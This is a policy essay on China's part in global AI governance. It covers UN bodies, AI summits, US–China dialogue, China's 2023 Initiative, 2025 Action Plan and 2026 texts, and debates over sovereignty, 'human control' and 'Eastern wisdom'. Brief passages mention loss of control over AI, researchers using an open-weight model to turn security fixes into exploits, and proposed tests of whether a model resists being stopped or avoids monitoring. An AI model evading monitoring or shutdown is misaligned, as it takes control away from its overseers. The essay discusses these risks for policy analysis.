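# China's Role in Global AI Governance: Diplomacy, Cooperation Offers and the "Eastern Wisdom" Approach

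## Where AI governance is negotiated, and how China came to take part

Global AI governance is the loose set of arrangements through which governments, companies and international bodies try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. No single organisation runs it, and little of it is binding. China joined late, after decades of mostly accepting international rules written by other states. It now hosts its own intergovernmental AI body, the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose founding members signed its agreement in July 2026. That year China also agreed to hold government talks on AI with the United States.

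The term "AI governance" covers many kinds of work, some with much more force than others. Two delegations can both ask for it when one wants safety tests and the other wants data centres. Statements of principle are the most common kind, such as the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI that UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted in 2021. Technical standards get less attention but can matter more, because engineers build to them. Treaties are rare, and the Council of Europe opened the first binding one on AI for signature in September 2024. Some governments run institutes that test the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Others concentrate on what diplomats call capacity-building, which is aid that gives a country the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use and govern AI.

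### The venues

Every state has a seat at the United Nations, including the many that build no frontier models. Two UN bodies deal specifically with AI. Each year, the 40 experts on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI review the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of at most two days where governments and others compare policies and discuss cooperation.

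Neither body has much power. The resolution that created both, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires panel members to serve in a personal capacity and allows no more than two of the same nationality. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe dangers but cannot tell governments how to respond. Both bodies cover only civilian AI. The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution on those terms without a vote. The first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The second meets in New York in May 2027, and its co-chairs have the harder job of consulting governments and agreeing "common understandings" on priorities.

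The AI summits are a separate series, which Britain started in November 2023 with a meeting at Bletchley Park on the dangers of frontier AI. South Korea, France and India hosted the summits that followed, and Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The summits usually produce a declaration that states can choose whether to sign. The host decides the guests and the agenda, and hosts have used that freedom to set priorities different from Bletchley's. Switzerland, for example, wants to stress participation in AI by all countries, including developing ones, La Télé reported.

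The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, also write AI principles and codes of conduct among themselves, but China belongs to neither. *Shaping AI's Future?*, an academic article on China's search for influence over AI rules, argues that geopolitics and liberal democratic values left China limited room in the early arrangements. China is a founding member of another group, BRICS, along with Brazil, Russia and India. South Africa and others joined later.

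That leaves talks between two governments, and on AI the pair that counts most is the United States and China. Diplomats sort such talks by who is in the room:

- Track 1 talks are between governments, and only these can produce a commitment.
- Track 1.5 talks mix officials with outside experts.
- Track 2 talks involve outside experts only, such as academics, engineers and retired officials.

The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have worked together on AI and security since October 2019, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Their dialogue is Track 2, meaning unofficial, so participants can try out ideas before either government has settled its position, which an official speaking on the record cannot easily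 do. According to the summary of Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (1 July 2026), mutual interest rather than mutual trust has kept the dialogue going.

Rivals join such talks mainly because of severe AI risks: AI-aided biological or cyber attacks, loss of human control over AI systems, and AI errors in nuclear command. How likely these are is still disputed. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, on its own or through malicious users. The central warning of the panel's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of capabilities. For the US–China talks, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce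 urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a short list of shared technical problems: cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures. Because the UN panel and Dialogue exclude military uses, states have to discuss nuclear command bilaterally or in arms-control forums.

### Who speaks for China

Many Chinese institutions issue statements on AI, and the same wording can bind companies or commit nobody, depending on which institution issues it. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) maps most of the system.

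Xi Jinping, who leads the Chinese Communist Party, and the Politburo Standing Committee, its innermost circle, are at the top of China's political hierarchy. Xi's speeches are the authoritative guide to general direction, though he is not involved in day-to-day policymaking. In 2018 he told the Politburo that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable", and Chinese officials have used the phrase since. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns this general direction into national plans. Qiao-Franco and van Beek call these plans "wish lists" because they signal political will and set goals but leave the ministries to work out the measures.

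The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, sets binding AI rules for Chinese companies. Its rules on deepfakes (2022) and generative AI (2023) carry fines and other penalties. The CAC tends to favour stricter control, while the science and industry ministries lean towards faster development. The balance usually shifts towards control after a public backlash against some use of AI, and towards development when fear of falling behind the United States grows. A CAC notice therefore shows what the law requires now but is a less reliable guide to what it will require in two years.

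The foreign ministry does most of the talking abroad. It issues position papers, and Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, has used the General Assembly to criticise US trade restrictions. Its statements are good evidence of the position China will defend in a negotiation, but weak evidence of what happens inside Chinese AI laboratories, which the ministry does not regulate. The commerce ministry has a narrower remit but more control over it. It responds to US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and administers China's own export licences under rules that exporters must follow.

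State media need more careful reading. Xinhua, the state news agency, and *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, are reliable for the official wording of what leaders said. Their commentaries show which arguments the leadership is content to see in print, but those arguments are not necessarily policy. Coverage can also differ by audience. *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (Wang and Chen, 2026), a Chinese-language Xinhua report on the first Global Dialogue, includes praise for China's work on capacity-building through the UN from the panel member Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai. Xinhua's English report on the same meeting, *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), is otherwise very similar but omits Song. He sits on the panel in a personal capacity, but the episode suggests that this may do little to separate an expert's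 message from the government's.

Think tanks and universities have close ties to the state but do not speak for it. Ministries commission research from them and appoint their scholars to expert committees, and their recommendations can reach officials through *pishi*, a channel for written advice. A think-tank paper is sometimes an early draft of policy, but often it has no effect. Two groups of scholars, one at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and another at the China University of Political Science and Law, have each written a full draft of a national AI law. The State Council put such a law on its work plans for 2023 and 2024, but Qiao-Franco and van Beek report that by April 2025 economic troubles had made it less of a priority. Hopeful statements from universities, such as Fudan University's (2026) judgement that the long-term prospects for US–China cooperation on AI "remain promising",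 are best read as informed opinion that carries no obvious risk for the people who wrote it.

There are also independent groups, such as Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation. Their commitments bind only themselves, though they often know the laboratories well. Independent work is sometimes hard to separate from official work. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which had contributors from Alibaba, Tencent, Nokia's Shanghai venture and several European universities. Much of it reads like an international expert report, but the CAC had set up the committee behind it a year earlier, and the report's complaint about "technological blockades" is familiar from Chinese diplomacy.

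Analysts disagree about how centrally China's AI policy and diplomacy are controlled. Qiao-Franco and van Beek argue that Western analysts overrate central control. In their view, neither Xi nor the party seems to intervene in the specifics of AI policy, and ministry documents cite Xi's slogans mostly to show loyalty. Their evidence is strongest for domestic regulation. Diplomacy looks more centralised, since Xi personally announced China's main statement of principles on AI. But even if leaders reach an agreement, there may be nobody to carry it out. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026), neither Beijing nor Washington has an institution that combines the technical capacity to evaluate models with authority over national security.

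### From the 2017 plan to 2026

China's interest in writing rules for AI grew out of a wider change in its foreign policy. Under Deng Xiaoping, who took power in the late 1970s, China's guiding principle was to keep a low profile and never claim leadership, so that it could concentrate on its own development. The 2008 financial crisis set off a long argument among Chinese strategists about whether that still made sense. Under Xi, in power since 2012, those who wanted a more active role prevailed. AI was an attractive area for that role because, as *Shaping AI's Future?* explains, nobody had yet written its norms, whereas institutions like the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank were decades old and hard to reshape.

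The State Council made the commitment explicit in July 2017 in its New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan is best known for its aim of making China a world leader in AI by 2030, but it also committed China to "actively participate in global governance of AI" and to deepen cooperation on international rules. Like other State Council plans, it contained no concrete measures. China took its first steps in UN agencies. The United States was out of UNESCO from 2018 to 2023, and Qiao-Franco and van Beek describe how China became the largest contributor to the agency's regular budget. Zeng Yi sat on the 24-member group that drafted UNESCO's AI ethics recommendation. At the International Telecommunication Union, where governments have more say than in industry-led standards bodies, Chinese delegates pressed for a remit that included AI.

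In October 2022 the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT, which Chinese models could not match at the time. After these setbacks, Chinese scholars who had thought their country level with the United States began to call China a "world leading follower". Qiao-Franco and van Beek think fear of isolation drove the diplomacy that followed as much as ambition did. The timing supports them, although the 2017 pledge shows that the ambition came first.

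In October 2023 Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative (the 2023 Initiative), and two weeks later Chinese officials attended the Bletchley Park summit. Chinese and American officials met on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in July the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building. In July 2025 China released the Global AI Governance Action Plan (the 2025 Action Plan) and proposed WAICO, and in August the UN created its two new bodies. In May 2026 Xi and President Trump agreed in Beijing to open a government dialogue on AI. The first UN Global Dialogue took place in early July, and the WAICO agreement was signed on 16 July. A US–China channel for AI incidents followed in September.

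### How close China is to the frontier

China's size alone would give it a voice in these venues, and its technical position makes it even harder to leave out. Chinese developers lead the world in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify because their core parameters are public. The leading American models are closed, so users can reach them only through the developer's service.

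*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, gives the latest estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. It takes each open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

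| Model | Score | Days behind the closed frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (US, closed) | 368 | 0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China, open-weight) | 337 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo (US, open-weight) | 323 | 177 |

Three months is a reasonable rough estimate of the lag, which grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. Using a different index, the research group Epoch AI calculates a slightly longer average lag of four months since January 2026 for the best open-weight models from any country. A third comparison makes Kimi look better. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that when Moonshot launched the model in October, Artificial Analysis scored it above every rival except Claude Opus 5.5. All these measures leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the true lag behind the best American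 systems may be longer.

The openness matters about as much for governance as the lag does. A company can withdraw or restrict a closed model if testers find something dangerous in it, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Skilled users can already do harm with open models. In October 2026, researchers got GLM 5.3, from the Beijing company Zhipu, to turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, a result listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. If safety rules bound only American companies, a capability those companies held back could appear a few months later in a Chinese model free to download.

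## The Chinese government's case: sovereignty, development and the United Nations

The Chinese government wants every state to help write the rules for AI, on equal terms and through the United Nations. It has made its case in four main texts: a statement of principles (2023), an action plan (2025), a white paper on global governance (June 2026) and a speech by Xi Jinping (July 2026). None is legally binding, but Chinese diplomats use their wording in negotiations, and that wording has changed in ways that affect how other governments could use it.

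### The 2023 Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. China's Permanent Mission to the UN sent it to the Secretary-General in its *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The full text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), has a preamble and eleven proposals.

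It begins with a "people-centered approach", under which AI should increase the wellbeing of humanity, keep society secure and help with problems such as climate change. "People" here means humanity as a whole. Individuals appear later, in proposals on personal privacy, ethical review, and bias based on ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender.

The Initiative's next principle is sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory and affairs. Anyone who provides AI products or services to another country should respect its sovereignty and obey its laws. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another state's internal affairs or its "social systems and social order". Sihao Huang's *Beijing’s Vision of Global AI Governance*, written soon after the announcement, traces how this clause developed. A Chinese position paper of November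 2022 had asked only that regulation suit "national conditions", and China's UN ambassador made a similar point to the Security Council in July 2023. The Initiative made the idea a separate principle.

In a clause on "AI for good", the Initiative asks states to work together against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and asks major powers in particular to be prudent with military AI. Its proposal on equality is that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or "social system", a phrase that covers one-party states. It also calls on developers to share knowledge and release AI on open-source terms. It opposes drawing ideological lines and forming exclusive groups that hold other countries back, as well as technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". Beijing usually uses the last phrase for sanctions, and here it refers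 mainly to the US export controls.

On safety, China asks for AI to be tested and regulated according to its level of risk. It also wants developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Huang found this close to what Britain, the United States and the European Union were proposing at the time. The Chinese word *ānquán* means both "safety" and "security", and Huang noticed that the official English text used "security" where earlier Chinese statements had "safety". Readers of the English text may therefore think the passage is about state security, when it also covers accidents and faulty models.

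The remaining clauses are about who decides. Under these clauses, decisions should rest on consensus, proceed gradually and fully respect differences between countries' policies, and developing countries should have more of a voice. China also supports discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, a much more cautious position than proposing one.

### What the 2025 Action Plan adds

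The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has 13 points, most of them about building and using AI.

| Topic | 2023 Initiative | 2025 Action Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Open source | Release AI on open-source terms | Cross-border developer communities, shared technical documents and safety guidelines; free flow only of "non-sensitive" resources |
| Computing infrastructure | No specific proposal | Clean power, networks, data centres and a common standard for computing power, with support for the Global South |
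| Data | Protect privacy; improve accuracy | Keep those protections, build datasets jointly and explore a global platform for sharing data |
| Standards | Develop norms and standards by broad consensus | Work through three named international bodies, with industry helping to speed things up |
| Safety | Test by level of risk; keep AI under human control | Share information on threats, prepare emergency responses and trace how people use AI services |
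| The UN | Discuss a new institution | Start the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue early |

One of the more practical ideas is a platform for "mutual recognition" of safety assessments. A country that joined could accept another's test results instead of repeating the tests, which would help governments that have no testing institute. Another point is that public bodies should lead by using AI in hospitals, schools and transport, and should check those systems regularly for safety.

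China also dropped its attacks on exclusive groups, coercive measures and ideological lines, keeping only a mild call to "reduce and remove technology barriers". The plan does not mention military AI or use the phrase "human control", though it does use "controllability". China may have softened its tone because a plan addressed to all countries is easier to endorse without an open quarrel with Washington.

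Wu (2025), a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, sees a new theory of progress in the plan. *From innovation to deployment* argues that China is treating AI as infrastructure, like roads or electricity, whose value comes more from wide use than from laboratory breakthroughs. Wide use also gives developers data and practical experience to improve the technology. Wu thinks this could speed up digital inclusion in developing countries, but criticises the plan's promises of inclusion as state-centred and says they "lack operational substance". The plan pledges greener computing, for example, without transparent carbon accounting or independent checks. Its text supports Wu's criticism, as it contains no budget, deadlines or body responsible for carrying out the 13 points.

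According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026), China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, issued a further plan with other departments on 17 July 2026. The plan covers eight areas of cooperation, including data, computing power and open source.

### The Global Governance Initiative, the white paper and Xi's speech

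In September 2025 Xi launched the Global Governance Initiative, which has almost the same name as the 2023 Initiative but covers the whole international system, from trade to outer space. The Foreign Ministry's *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025) bases it on five ideas: sovereign equality, the international rule of law, multilateralism, a people-centred approach and real results. The ministry sees a shortage of rules in several areas, including AI, and promises to give priority to new ones. It also denies wanting to overturn the existing order or create a framework outside it.

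The State Council Information Office's white paper, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), followed on 17 June 2026. Its 45 pages are mostly about war, trade, development and reform of the UN, so it is mainly useful for showing where AI fits in China's view of the world. It argues that the postwar system is sound in principle but that powerful states ignore it when it suits them, that developing countries have too few seats and too little influence, and that new fields such as AI lack rules. Its remedy is to reform the UN system and keep it at the centre of global governance. Its one specific demand on AI is that weapon systems stay under human control "at all times", though it also calls for preventing an AI arms race. At the launch, the planning official Zhou Haibing said China would also explore cooperation with other countries on regulating AI, according to Liu Yuanyuan's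 report in *Science and Technology Daily* (2026).

China claims support for the Global Governance Initiative from nearly 160 countries and international organisations. More than 60 countries have joined a "Group of Friends", which is a better measure of commitment because joining requires a government to act. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes a tension between the scale of the ambitions in China's white paper and the country's restraint about paying for them.

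Xi (2026), in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, returned to AI at the World AI Conference on 17 July, the day after WAICO's founding members signed its agreement. He called for openness and innovation, attention to risk, respect for different civilisations, and better global governance. Much of this was familiar, but the warning that AI should not erode the "uniqueness" of national cultures was more prominent than in the earlier AI texts. It draws on cultural and philosophical ideas that Chinese officials increasingly use to justify their approach. Xi also warned against "new historical injustice" in AI, which links the technology to a longer story about countries that missed earlier industrial revolutions or suffered from them.

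The passage on risk went further than before. Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for measures to prevent loss of control. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments published by a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin identifies this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control over AI in particular. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also in the *Forum*, points to where the passage comes in the speech, since Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end or mention it in passing. Lu suggests that Beijing took little interest in the dangers of the most powerful models while China's own models lagged, and now has more reason to engage.

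### From shared risks to a seat for every state

Taken together, the texts make an argument with three premises:

1. AI's effects cross borders.
2. A few countries and companies hold the technology.
3. If those few write the rules, the rules will serve them.
4. Therefore states should make the rules in a forum where each of them has a seat, and the UN is the one that already exists.

Few governments would dispute the first premise, because a criminal group can use a model built in one country to attack hospitals in another, and a flaw in a widely used model affects every country that depends on it. On the second, China's premier, Li Qiang, warned in July 2025 of an emerging AI "monopoly", according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. In *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), Xiao Qian, vice dean of Tsinghua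 University's institute for international AI governance, draws on the UN scientific panel's idea that the "AI divide" increasingly separates countries that can shape AI's future from those that cannot. By that definition, a country can have wide access to chatbots and still be disadvantaged because it has no say in how AI develops.

Most of the disagreement is over the third premise. Beijing's best evidence is the export controls. Washington says they protect national security, while Beijing sees a leading power using security as a justification for slowing a competitor. *Conflicting views* (Khodachek and Leksyutina, 2026) extends this argument to scientific research. It describes the Genesis Mission, a US programme that joins data from national laboratories with private computing power, as open to trusted partners and restricted for others, and China as offering wider participation through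 the UN. Khodachek and Leksyutina work at Russian institutions and wrote for a think tank run by *China Daily*, a state newspaper, so their sympathy for China's position is to be expected. Still, countries outside American alliances have reason to worry about access.

China is also one of the few countries that hold advanced AI, since its models are close to the frontier. If these countries write rules that suit themselves, other states should be as wary of Chinese drafts as of American ones. China officially responds that it remains a developing country and will always belong to the Global South. Johanna Costigan, writing in the DigiChina forum, finds that claim increasingly strained as China's economic power grows.

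A better answer for Beijing is that China would have one of 193 seats in the UN process it recommends, so other states could reject self-serving Chinese proposals. The argument therefore holds even if China is acting in its own interest. This is the strongest part of the case, and it explains why the UN appeals to governments that belong to neither the G7 nor the OECD.

Equal representation does not guarantee effective rules, though. The 2023 Initiative calls for decisions by consensus, which lets any determined state hold them up. The states with the most advanced AI could then block the rules that would restrict them most, and China would benefit from this as much as the United States. States do not have equal power throughout the UN either, since China is one of five countries with a veto in the Security Council. In the white paper, the government supports more seats on the Council for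 developing countries. It also concedes that multilateral bodies often discuss problems but fail to reach decisions or to act on them, and it blames states that neglect their obligations. It proposes a faster and more transparent UN, with major powers setting an example. That may be right in the long run, but UN reform has taken decades, and new AI models appear every few months.

China's position that the UN should be at the centre raises the question of why it founded WAICO. The white paper suggests an answer in its account of the International Organization for Mediation, another body that China initiated, based in Hong Kong. The government presents that body as filling a gap and complementing existing courts and arbitration. China could defend WAICO in the same way, and the defence would hold as long as WAICO's work fed into the UN's and did not compete with it.

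### Why Beijing treats underdevelopment as a security problem

Western governments often discuss AI security and AI aid in separate meetings. China's texts combine the two, and the preamble to the 2023 Initiative puts "equal emphasis on development and security". This is partly a bid for support from developing countries, which far outnumber AI powers, but it also follows from a chain of reasoning.

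The Chinese government's case starts with inequality between countries. In the white paper, the government argues that the world cannot be stable while the gap between rich and poor keeps growing. Xiao applies this to AI, warning that a widening gap between technology and governance could undermine progress as well as international peace and trust. Neither explains how a gap in AI capability would lead to conflict, so this part of the case relies more on a general view of history than on evidence about AI.

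Weak defences are a more convincing link between capacity-building and safety. A government with no specialists, computing power or testing laboratory cannot check the models its hospitals use or respond well when criminals attack its power grid with AI. Other countries are also at risk, because attackers can work from places that lack the means to stop them. The 2023 Initiative recommends using AI to prevent AI risks, which such a government cannot do without help. In this sense, capacity-building would be a safety measure even if every country were equally rich.

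Another worry is dependence. A state that relies on foreign chips or a foreign model can lose access when the supplier's government changes its policy, as China has with advanced chips. Xi's complaint in July 2026 about countries that "overstretch" national security follows from this experience, because one state's protective measure makes another less secure. In the white paper, the government generalises the idea, calling humanity an "indivisible community of security" and criticising countries that seek absolute safety for themselves at others' expense.

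Xiao adds that for many countries in the Global South, better farming, schools and disaster warnings are more immediate concerns than debates about governing frontier models. In Xiao's view, proponents of a safety agenda that leaves these out will have difficulty getting those countries to cooperate.

Sharing AI for development can spread danger along with benefits. An open-weight model lets a poor country build its own medical assistant without a foreign supplier's permission, but it also lets a skilled attacker remove the safeguards. To address this, the 2025 Action Plan calls for safety guidelines for open-source communities and limits free exchange to "non-sensitive" resources. It does not define "sensitive", so each government would decide for itself what counts. A government could then withhold advanced chips as sensitive, which is roughly what Beijing accuses Washington of doing.

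### What a government could do with the word "sovereignty"

An example shows why the wording matters. Suppose the health ministry of a developing country wants an AI model to answer patients' questions, and an American company and a Chinese company are bidding for the contract.

Under the 2023 wording, sovereignty is mainly a duty on suppliers. The ministry could require both companies to follow local rules on medical records and reject either one if it refused. If the chosen model began steering patients towards a political party, the government could call that interference in its internal affairs. The duty applies equally to Chinese and American companies. It is less useful if the ministry's own engineers download open weights and run them locally, because the developer then has no continuing service to bring into line with local law.

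The 2025 Action Plan mentions sovereignty twice, but neither passage places a duty on suppliers. The first lists national sovereignty among the plan's general principles, and the second calls for a fair system of global digital governance that respects "developmental differences". This wording helps a country's diplomats more than its health ministry. If a UN draft required expensive yearly audits of medical AI, the diplomats could use the wording to refuse a uniform rule and ask for a longer timetable or lighter duties. It does not cover how companies bidding to supply AI should behave.

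Xi did not use the word "sovereignty" in the 2026 speech. The closest idea is that AI should not damage the uniqueness of national cultures, so the ministry could object to a model that ignored local languages or customs. It could also protest if Washington stopped the American company from selling. If the ministry rejected the Chinese bid because it feared Beijing might gain access to patient records, the 2023 wording would support a state's right to set and enforce its own data rules. But Beijing could use Xi's wording to complain that the ministry was overstretching national security.

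*China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published on 22 July, five days after the speech, returns to sovereignty and calls for respect for "digital sovereignty". It says that every country may choose its own AI products and its own path in developing AI, and that no country should have to take sides. The health ministry could now cite this policy to defend buying the Chinese model against American pressure. Read literally, the policy would also let it buy the American model against Chinese pressure. But the paper also condemns "over-securitization", so the dispute over patient records would remain. The health ministry would call its refusal a free choice, and Beijing could call it over-securitization.

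China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes digital sovereignty as a successor to "cyber sovereignty", its older principle that states should govern the internet within their borders, and as a "new step" in carrying out the Global Governance Initiative. Xi's silence was therefore probably a choice for the occasion and not a change of policy, since sovereign equality had come first among the white paper's five ideas only a month before. The meaning of sovereignty did change between 2023 and 2026, from a limit on foreign suppliers to a right of governments to choose among them. This suits China, which now has competitive models to sell.

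### Equal states and the people inside them

If the UN adopted China's procedure in full, every state would have an equal say on an AI treaty. That would settle which governments have to agree, but leave open what a government may do with AI to the people it governs.

The 2025 concept paper defines sovereign equality to include the right to take part in global decisions, the right to choose a social system and freedom from outside interference in domestic affairs. The first gives small states a voice, but the last gives any state a reason to reject questions about how it uses AI on its own population. Critics argue that the real purpose of the sovereignty language is to protect state control. Even if Beijing is entirely sincere, states could still use the definition to reject such questions.

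China's official reply is that global governance exists for people. The ministry calls them its "fundamental actors" and their wellbeing its ultimate benefit. In the white paper, the government says that states protect human rights through security, advance them through development and promote them through cooperation. It notes that China has joined 29 international human rights instruments and served six terms on the UN Human Rights Council. On this view, a person without a clinic or a school gains little from a right that exists only on paper, and a state needs resources and order before it can protect anyone.

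This argument has some merit. If foreign companies and governments make all the decisions about a medical AI model, patients in a country with no say have no one to argue for them. Giving their government a say does protect them, though indirectly. Development can also provide things people need more urgently than a complaints procedure.

The reply does not cover cases where the government itself causes the harm. If a police algorithm wrongly puts a woman on a watch list and she loses her job, more development will not correct the error, and her government's equal vote at the United Nations gives her no way to challenge it. The privacy clause in the 2023 Initiative is little help because it opposes the "illegal" collection and use of personal information, and her own government decides what is legal. The clauses on ethics and discrimination are more promising because they call for accountability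 and respect for different groups' rights, but they create no international body to which she could appeal.

Equality among states also depends on who counts as a state. Costigan cites Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Taiwan is developing a language model from its own government data, traditional characters and the languages of its ethnic minorities, partly to depend less on Chinese models. This is close to what Xi recommended when he spoke of protecting cultural diversity, but Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting the project.

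### What "human control" means

The phrase "human control" appears in the 2023 Initiative, the white paper and Xi's speech, but none of them defines it, so in practice it could describe several incompatible arrangements. It covers an officer who approves every strike by an armed drone, and arguably also one who watches a hundred drones choose their own targets and can call them off. For a general-purpose model, it might mean that engineers can shut the model down, that auditors can inspect it, or that a government can decide what output the public receives from it.

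Chinese usage makes this ambiguity worse. Arcesati notes that "controllability" in Chinese policy can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the Communist Party's leading theory journal, published the day before Xi's speech, appears to use the term broadly, to include preserving human judgement and power as machines make more decisions. Xi's distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks may point to a narrower engineering concern, since an inherent risk could be a flaw in the model itself. Arcesati does not think the speech is enough to show that China's leaders share the fear of many AI safety researchers that a highly capable system could pursue goals its makers never intended.

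The texts do contain parts of a working definition of "human control". The 2023 Initiative uses the term alongside a call for technologies that people can review, monitor and trace. An inspector could check for these properties, for example by asking whether a developer keeps records of what its system did. Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response covers what should happen when control starts to fail. Beijing could also reply that it has always recommended a gradual approach, and that a precise definition written today might not fit AI systems a few years from now.

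China's July 2026 position paper makes the most practical proposal, calling for global standards for testing the risk levels of large models. Governments would then have to choose specific tests, such as whether operators can stop a model partway through a task or whether it tries to avoid monitoring. The foreign ministry has not said which tests it would accept or who would run them on Chinese models.

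## The claim that Eastern thought offers a distinct approach to AI

Chinese state media and a number of scholars claim that Chinese, or more broadly Eastern, traditions offer a different understanding of technology from Western ones and would improve how people govern it. China's official case for putting the UN at the centre of AI governance does not depend on philosophy, since a government can want an equal say over AI rules without appealing to any philosophical tradition.

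### Who uses the phrase "Eastern wisdom"

The state-run Global Times published a clear example of this claim, *Leading experts hail China's initiative on AI governance*, on 22 November 2023, about a month after Xi announced the 2023 Initiative. The article ran under the line "Eastern wisdom in intelligent world", but only one of the three Chinese experts it quotes makes the claim about Eastern wisdom. Zeng Yi defends the Initiative as support for the UN's work and does not mention the East. Brian Tse, founder of Concordia AI, lists practical steps for Beijing and Washington.

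The cultural claim comes from Liu Wei, who directs a laboratory for human-machine interaction at the Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. He credits China with "injecting Eastern wisdom into the global governance system" and calls this wisdom crucial for managing AI.

The official slogan uses "Chinese wisdom" rather than "Eastern wisdom" and pairs it with "Chinese solutions". Both terms appear in the introduction to a set of essays on the 2023 Initiative from China Social Sciences Network, a state academic website, which the legal scholar Larry Catá Backer republished with translations as *为全球人工智能治理提供中国方案 [Providing a Chinese solution for global AI governance]* (2024). "Chinese wisdom" is mostly a way to credit China with a proposal. Testing AI by level of risk counts as Chinese wisdom because Xi proposed it, even though other governments propose the same. "Eastern wisdom"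 is a bolder phrase because it attributes a shared way of thinking to many countries, including some that distrust Beijing.

One of the essays, by Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, has "Chinese wisdom" in its title and names three ways in which the 2023 Initiative differs from Western approaches. Two of them, opposing exclusive groups and giving developing countries a stronger voice, are political. Only the other, the "people-centered" principle, draws on philosophy. Lu traces it to *minben*, an ancient doctrine that the state exists to serve the people. Lu credits the Initiative with "uniqueness and superiority" but also says that China issued it to find common ground, not to set itself apart.

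Xi was more modest in July 2026. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) reports that he wanted "human wisdom and international consensus" to guide AI. He also hoped AI would help cultivate "a garden of civilizations", as quoted in China Today's *From solo to symphony* (2026). Both expressions treat Chinese culture as one among many. In the state press, Beijing Review's *Balancing capability and responsibility* (2026) goes further and lists "cultural philosophy", along with technology and a development model, among the foundations of a distinctly Chinese paradigm for AI.

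### Liu Wei's argument

Liu starts from the slogan "AI for good", which he thinks may be hard to justify in a Western context. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Technology is a fact, something that exists in the material world.
2. Goodness is a demand of ethics, about what ought to be.
3. Western thinkers still dispute whether anyone can derive such a demand from a fact.
4. AI is a tool, and the outlook, understanding and means of the people who make and use it decide where it goes.
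5. "Technology for good" therefore depends on the goodness of people.
6. Regulation should therefore put ethics first and settle who is responsible for what.

The dispute in step 3 is usually traced to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who complained that moral writers move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. For example, a hospital can measure how accurately a model predicts which patients will survive, but it can't determine from that measurement alone whether to give beds to the patients most likely to survive or to the sickest.

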